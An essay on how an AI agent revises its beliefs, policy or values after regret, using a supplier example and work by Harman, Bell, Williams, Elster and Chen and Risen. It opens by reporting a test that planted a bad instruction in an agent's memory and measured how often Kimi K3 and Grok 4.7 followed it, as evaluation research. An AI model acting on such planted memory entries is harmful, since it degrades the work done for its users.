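Planting a bad instruction in an agent's memory is not an adequate substitute for a lesson the agent wrote itself. Nakayashiki stored a bare instruction to use the worse tool, which Kimi K3 never followed and Grok 4.7 followed in 4 of 1,024 answers. After reading their own lessons about a chance failure, both models chose the worse tool in more than 10 percent of cases.

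A small test could miss the problem. If lessons lead the agent to choose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, a test with 20 tasks has about an 8 percent chance of showing no errors. If a model makes no errors on 256 tasks, its true error rate is probably below about 1.2 percent. The designer should repeat the test for each model, because the same instructions had no measurable effect on some models and a large effect on others. Testing whether the memory helps over time also requires several complete runs with the tasks in different orders.

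## What regret may change: beliefs, policy or values

Suppose the agent orders from A, the goods arrive late, and another customer then tells it that B delivered on time that week. The agent wishes it had ordered from B, which would have brought 100 instead of 0. That wish could lead it to revise its beliefs about the suppliers, its rule for choosing between them, or how much it cares about punctuality. Each change needs a different justification. The word "regret" also has three meanings.

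### Regret as a feeling, a cost and a measure

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman separates two attitudes that people call regret. Someone may wish, all things considered, that they had acted otherwise, or may only recognise that their choice had a bad side. The supplier agent has the first attitude, since it would swap 0 for 100. It can still judge the order sound, because the wish depends on a fact it learned after ordering.

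In theories of choice, regret is a cost that an agent can foresee and pay to avoid. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) argues that people sometimes seem to violate expected utility theory because the theory describes outcomes only in terms of money. After a decision, a person may learn that another option would have been better and feel a loss, and some people will give up money to avoid that. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In a simple version, the value of getting *x* when another choice would have brought *y* is

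value(*x*) + *R*(value(*x*) − value(*y*))

where *R* is negative when *x* is worse than *y*. (Loomes and Sugden also allow for rejoicing when it is better.)

Suppose A loses 1 parcel in 100, each lost parcel costs the agent 100, and A sells a guarantee for 2 that covers the loss. Going without the guarantee costs 1 on average, so an agent that counts only money should decline it. Now suppose ending up *g* worse off than under the other choice feels as bad as losing a further *g*²/50. An agent that declined the guarantee and lost a parcel would be 98 worse off than if it had bought it, which adds 192 in regret. The average loss from declining, including regret, is then 1 + 0.01 × 192 = 2.92. The average loss from buying is 2 plus about 0.08 for the mild regret of not having needed the guarantee, so the agent should buy it.

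Bell suggests that including regret may make the theory a better guide to what people should do, as well as a better description of what they do. Before calling the purchase a mistake, a reviewer therefore needs to know whether the agent counted its own future regret among its values. An agent that dislikes regret also has a motive not to ask how B's deliveries went. Not asking would deprive it of reports that help to correct the false impressions that the hot stove effect produces.

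In learning theory, regret is a measure of performance. It is the total that the best single action would have earned over *T* rounds, minus what the agent earned:

Regret = maxₐ Σ valueₜ(*a*) − Σ valueₜ(*a*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the agent's choice in round *t*. In the following example, the agent leaves A after one late delivery and returns after B has been late twice.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
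|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Result from B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Agent's choice | A | A | B | B | A | |
| Agent's result | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

The best single supplier was A, so the agent's regret is 400 − 200 = 200.

It is unfair to judge a single decision by this measure. With only one round, the best action in hindsight is to order from whichever supplier happened to do better, so an agent that orders from A has a regret of 100 whenever A is late and B is on time. If delays are independent, this happens in 12 percent of weeks, so the agent's average regret is 12.

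Over many rounds, the comparison is much fairer because the formula uses one supplier for the whole period, so the two suppliers' lucky weeks largely cancel out in the totals. Over 50 weeks, B earns more than A only about 1 percent of the time, and the expected regret of always ordering from A is about 2 in total, or 0.04 a week. A comparison that switched to the luckier supplier each week would average 92, and even the best possible policy would fall short of that by 12 a week, however many weeks passed.

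An agent that sees both suppliers' results can keep its regret low without knowing the odds, whatever order the late deliveries come in. One method picks each supplier with a probability proportional to *e* to the power of η times the supplier's total so far, where η is a small constant. For two suppliers and results between 0 and 100, the best choice of η keeps expected regret to at most

100 × √(*T* ln 2 / 2)

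This is about 416 over 50 weeks, or 8.3 a week. Over 5,000 weeks it is about 4,163, or only 0.8 a week. High regret over a long period is therefore a reason to change the policy, while regret over one order justifies at most a small change in beliefs about the suppliers. The measure treats the results in the table as fixed, so it does not account for any effect the agent's choices had on them. If A gives priority to loyal customers, for example, the agent's own switching may have caused some of A's delays.

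### Moral luck

When a decision harms other people, a reviewer may also ask whether the agent deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as occurring when we can correctly judge someone morally even though a significant part of what we judge them for was beyond their control. Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase in the 1970s, expected it to sound like a contradiction. A book chapter also called *Moral luck* explains that it sounds like one because many people assume morality is immune to luck, a view that Immanuel Kant worked out most fully. On this view, moral judgment depends on whether the agent meant well and took the care the situation required.

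Thomas Nagel replied to Williams with an example that challenges this view. A driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time. If no child appears, he has only a little negligence to regret, though he was just as negligent. Nagel thought the problem was hard to limit to such cases, because luck also affects the situations people face and their characters. If we excuse people for everything that depends on luck, we may have nothing left to judge them for.

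One reply is that we blame the unlucky driver more because the accident is evidence that he was careless. We rarely know how careless someone was, and careless drivers hit more people. If we knew two drivers had been equally careless, we should blame them equally.

Zimmerman, who defended the evidence-based standard for decisions, offers another reply. He distinguishes how much a person is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. The driver who kills a child is responsible for a death as well as for neglecting his brakes, but he is no more blameworthy as a person than an equally negligent driver who hits no one. Suppose two agents skip the strike check, and only one of them meets a strike. The unlucky agent is also responsible for a lost delivery, but both made the same mistake, with an average loss of 2.

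Other philosophers accept moral luck and think that results affect how much blame people deserve. If they are right, the unlucky agent would owe more to the people it harmed, but the score for its decision would stay the same.

### Agent-regret

In Williams's best-known example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret, which people can feel only about their own actions. Friends will rightly tell the driver that he wasn't to blame, but Williams points out that they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too quickly and felt no more than a spectator would.

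A critic can say that agent-regret is irrational. If the driver did nothing wrong, he has no reason to feel worse about himself than a passenger in the same lorry. His stronger feelings may be natural and even attractive, but on this view they come from confusing causing a death with being at fault for it.

Williams thought this took too narrow a view of rationality. The driver can know he wasn't at fault and still accurately think "I killed a child", which no bystander can. That thought may lead him to visit the family or offer help. Others argue that because he values not harming people, he can fairly judge that his action fell short of that value without accusing himself of breaking a duty. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of accepting the consequences of one's actions beyond what strict fault requires. She thinks we should blame two equally reckless drivers equally, but that the one who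 killed someone ought to feel worse.

These replies make agent-regret reasonable as a response to what happened, but they don't make it evidence of a mistake. The lorry driver would be wrong to conclude from his distress that he must have been driving badly, or that he should never drive again. Similarly, if A's late delivery leaves a customer without goods, the supplier agent can apologise, refund the customer and still order from A the next week.

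### Sour grapes

A late delivery isn't evidence about whether punctuality matters, but an agent can come to value punctuality less after one, which makes the result easier to accept.

In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the political theorist Jon Elster studied how people adapt what they want to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this kind of adaptation from deliberately learning to be content with less, because it happens without the person choosing or noticing it. He also distinguishes it from rationalisation, which changes a person's beliefs about an option instead of how much they want it. Tasting the grapes could disprove the fox's new belief that they are unripe, but if the fox's values have changed so that it no longer wants ripe grapes, tasting them may not bring the old values back.

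The supplier agent might do the same after the late delivery by deciding that lateness was never very important. Suppose it now rates a late delivery at 70 instead of 0, although nothing has shown that lateness does less harm. A and B are then worth 94 and 88, so it still orders from A. But switching to B in a strike week now appears to gain only 88 − 70 = 18, so the strike check appears to be worth 0.05 × 18 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 it costs. If lateness is as harmful as before, the agent loses 2 a week on average by dropping the check. It also becomes less likely to notice the loss, because late deliveries no longer look like failures.

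### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Values may also shift towards whatever the agent has chosen. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. After choosing, people tended to rate the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower, a change psychologists call "spreading". They explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In this account, the rejected product's attractive features conflict with having rejected it, so people come to like the product less.

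For about 50 years, researchers took spreading as evidence that choices change preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imperfect measures of what people like, and a choice reveals something that the first rating missed. A second rating will therefore tend to agree with the choice, even if people give that rating before they choose.

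Suppose people rank 15 art prints and then choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth. Three-quarters choose the seventh and the rest choose the ninth. People probably choose the print they liked more all along, so suppose that when they rank the prints again, they each place their chosen print four ranks above the other. The seventh print's average lead over the ninth is still two ranks, since 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. But researchers measure spreading, which is how much the chosen print's lead over the rejected one grows. Spreading is 4 − 2 = 2 ranks for people who chose the seventh print and 4 + 2 = 6 for people who chose the ninth, which started two ranks behind. The average is 3 ranks, even though nobody has changed their mind.

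Some studies compared choosers with a control group that ranked everything twice but made no choice between the two items. They usually left out people who had chosen the lower-ranked item, about a quarter of the choosers on average. They could not leave out the matching people in the control group, because nobody knew what those people would have chosen, so the comparison favoured the choosers from the start.

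An experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys had a similar problem. Researchers found three items that a child seemed to like equally, offered two of them, and then offered the rejected one against the third. If the first choice had no effect, they expected children to pick the rejected item half the time. Children picked it 37 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when they had made no first choice. But a child may slightly prefer some items to others. Items A, B and C can be ranked in six orders, and choosing A over B leaves three: ABC, ACB and CAB. B ranks above C in only one of these. If the orders are equally likely, a child with fixed tastes should pick B a third of the time, so the result doesn't show that rejecting B made it less attractive.

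To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had University of Chicago students rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the others chose after it, so in the second group the choice couldn't have caused any spreading between the two rankings. The table gives the average spread in ranks.

| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
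|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Study 2 (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In both studies, students' rankings moved towards a choice they hadn't yet made. In Study 1, the difference between the groups was not significant. Chen and Risen also analysed that study in the traditional way, leaving out students who had chosen the ninth print before the second ranking, and got a significant result (*p* = 0.046) that would have been taken as evidence of changed preferences. In Study 2, students knew they would receive the print they chose. Choosing first seemed to add a full rank of spread, but the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06), so the study did not rule out a real effect of choosing.

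Chen and Risen also offered a proof that stable preferences must produce spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is incorrect as stated, though a more limited version of the result holds. They add that spreading has appeared in designs that should be free of the problem. The error in the proof doesn't affect the students' results, which show directly that spreading can come before a choice.

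Later studies corrected for the fact that choices reveal existing preferences. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants. They found that choosing had an average effect on preferences of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and no evidence that selective publication explained it. In another experiment, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs for the rejected ones. People later became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Existing preferences don't explain this result, because people had first chosen the other face.

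The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* asked participants to compare the items directly and found no evidence that choosing changed their preferences. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested choices between lotteries that paid real money. One lottery, for example, gave a 32 percent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. The researchers first paired it with an obviously worse alternative for some participants and an obviously better one for others, so that chance decided who chose it and who rejected it. Everyone then compared it with a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

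Across eight such comparisons, people who had chosen the original lotteries picked them again 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The test was preregistered, and its main analysis covered 586 people. It examined only whether the act of choosing matters when the first choice is obvious. Brehm's participants had to give up something they also liked, which may be what makes people revise their preferences. People also know exactly what a lottery offers, and they may have firmer preferences about money than about art.

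The corrected studies suggest that choosing can change preferences moderately when the options are close and hard to compare. An agent that finds A's service more pleasant after a year of choosing A shouldn't assume that choosing A made it like A more. It may have liked A better from the start and rated A too low in its first log entry. If the agent rates the options two separate times before choosing, it can see how much its ratings vary without a choice.

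### Learning what one likes

Some revisions of value are legitimate. An agent may not know how much it will enjoy something until it tries it, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic mention an economic theory in which people discover their tastes through consumption. Suppose an agent buys a new kind of coffee for itself, expecting it to be worth 50, and finds after several cups that it is worth 80. Its taste may have been the same all along, in which case it has learned a fact about itself. One cup on a bad morning is weak evidence, so the agent should average over several, just as it would with deliveries.

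In other cases, an apparent change of values is a change of beliefs. An agent may score late deliveries less harshly because its spare stock lasted through a delay. It still wants to keep its customers supplied, but it has learned that late deliveries interfere with this less than it thought. If the spare stock runs out, the agent should score lateness more harshly again.

The direction in which an agent revises its ratings can help separate learning from sour grapes. An agent usually chooses the option it rates highest, and that rating tends to be too high because overestimated options are more likely to come out on top. An agent that assesses its results honestly should therefore be disappointed slightly more often than not. If its ratings nearly always rise for what it got and fall for what it missed, it is probably adjusting its values to its results. It should be especially suspicious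 when it lowers its rating of something it has never tried.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

An agent may also defend a choice by saying that it is happy with the result. Harman asks when this is good reasoning. In one example, she is choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film, and concludes that she should work because she will be glad of it the next day. This seems sensible. But suppose a 14-year-old girl reasons that she should have a baby now because she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl should wait, even though her prediction is correct and her later gladness would be reasonable.

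The two arguments have the same form, and both seem to rely on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be in at least as good a position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If your future self will be at least as well informed as you are, you can treat that person as an expert, because you are both trying to believe what is true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change.

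Preferences don't always have a common aim of this kind. Once the child exists, the mother loves that particular child and can reasonably prefer the life in which she had them, even if she accepts that waiting would have been better overall. Before conceiving, she has no such attachment, so the same preference would have been unreasonable then. Her later preference therefore can't justify the choice. Harman concludes that the principle is false.

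A seemingly simpler objection is that the girl would be glad either way, since if she waited, she would love the child she had later, so the same argument would support both choices. Harman agrees that this reveals a mistake but doesn't think it explains what the mistake is. People often say that someone who will be happy with either option "can't go wrong", but the girl can. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't explain the mistake either. Harman imagines Mary, a mother of four who is only just managing, and whose whole family would be worse off if she had a fifth child. Mary would be intensely glad of the child once it existed, and only mildly glad of having been prudent, but she still shouldn't have it.

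A more cautious rule would rely on gladness only when the other choice would bring regret. In the cases above, the agent would be glad either way, so the rule doesn't apply and the cases don't refute it. Harman leaves open whether it is true. It would fail if an experience could make someone reasonably averse to a choice that was in fact best, just as love can make someone reasonably attached to one that wasn't, but she finds no clear example of such an aversion.

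In Harman's account, unlike in sour grapes, the later preference needn't involve any error. She discusses deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured their deafness in infancy. Some critics treat such gladness as an adaptation to something the person can't escape. Harman thinks people can reasonably value the lives and characters they have, but she doesn't think this settles what parents should choose for a baby whose character is still unformed. She also holds that deafness is worse for a child than hearing. She acknowledges that this claim is controversial, but her objection to arguing from later gladness doesn't depend on it.

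Later gladness is good evidence that a choice was right when it comes from the same facts that made the choice right. For example, Harman will be glad she worked on the paper because working was better. Gladness is not good evidence when it comes from misleading evidence, from love for someone the choice brought into the agent's life, or from the agent's inability to identify with the person they would otherwise have become. If one of these applies but the agent has no way of knowing, Harman says the agent is unlucky and hasn't reasoned badly.

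Suppose the supplier agent switches to B, and a year later it is glad that it did. If it is glad because B has been on time more often than A, the deliveries support the switch. But if it has simply grown fond of B's driver, its gladness is weak evidence, because it would probably have grown fond of A's driver too. If the agent would be glad 95 percent of the time after a good switch and 90 percent of the time after a bad one, then by Bayes' theorem being glad raises a 50 percent confidence in the switch only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

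The same problem can affect advice from others. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman who can't imagine parenthood could still decide rationally by relying on what parents tell her about its value. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they may base their advice on being glad that their children exist. Similarly, a customer who has used B for ten years may be a poor guide. The agent would do better to ask how often B was late than whether the customer is happy.

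### Storing beliefs and values separately

A program can store its beliefs and values separately. The supplier agent might keep the on-time records in one table and the worth of each outcome in another, and multiply them when it chooses. After the late delivery, it updates A's record and leaves the worth of a late delivery at 0. It can set a stricter rule for changing the worth of an outcome, such as requiring evidence that its spare stock lasted.

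Many reinforcement learning programs store only one number for each action, an estimate of the average reward that follows it. Suppose such a program values A at 80 and, after a late delivery, lowers the figure to 72, using a learning rate of 0.1. If an on-time delivery is worth 100, the new figure could mean that A is on time 72 percent of the time and a late delivery is worth 0. It could also mean that A is still on time 80 percent of the time and a late delivery is worth −40, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72.

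The difference affects the value of B, the other supplier. If A has become less reliable, B is still worth 60. If lateness has become more harmful, B's value should fall to 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 40 = 44, because B is also sometimes late. An agent with separate tables can make either change and immediately work out the new values. A program with a single number for each action can't distinguish the two changes, and its estimate for B changes only after B delivers late.

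A program trained only to repeat rewarded actions may not store even these estimates. Under REINFORCE, an on-time delivery makes ordering from the same supplier more likely, but the update doesn't record whether the supplier was reliable, the result was valuable or the week was lucky. A large network could still learn to represent facts and goals separately, but the training rule doesn't require it to. Unless it does, a reviewer can't instruct the program to learn only about A from a late delivery and leave its concern for punctuality unchanged.
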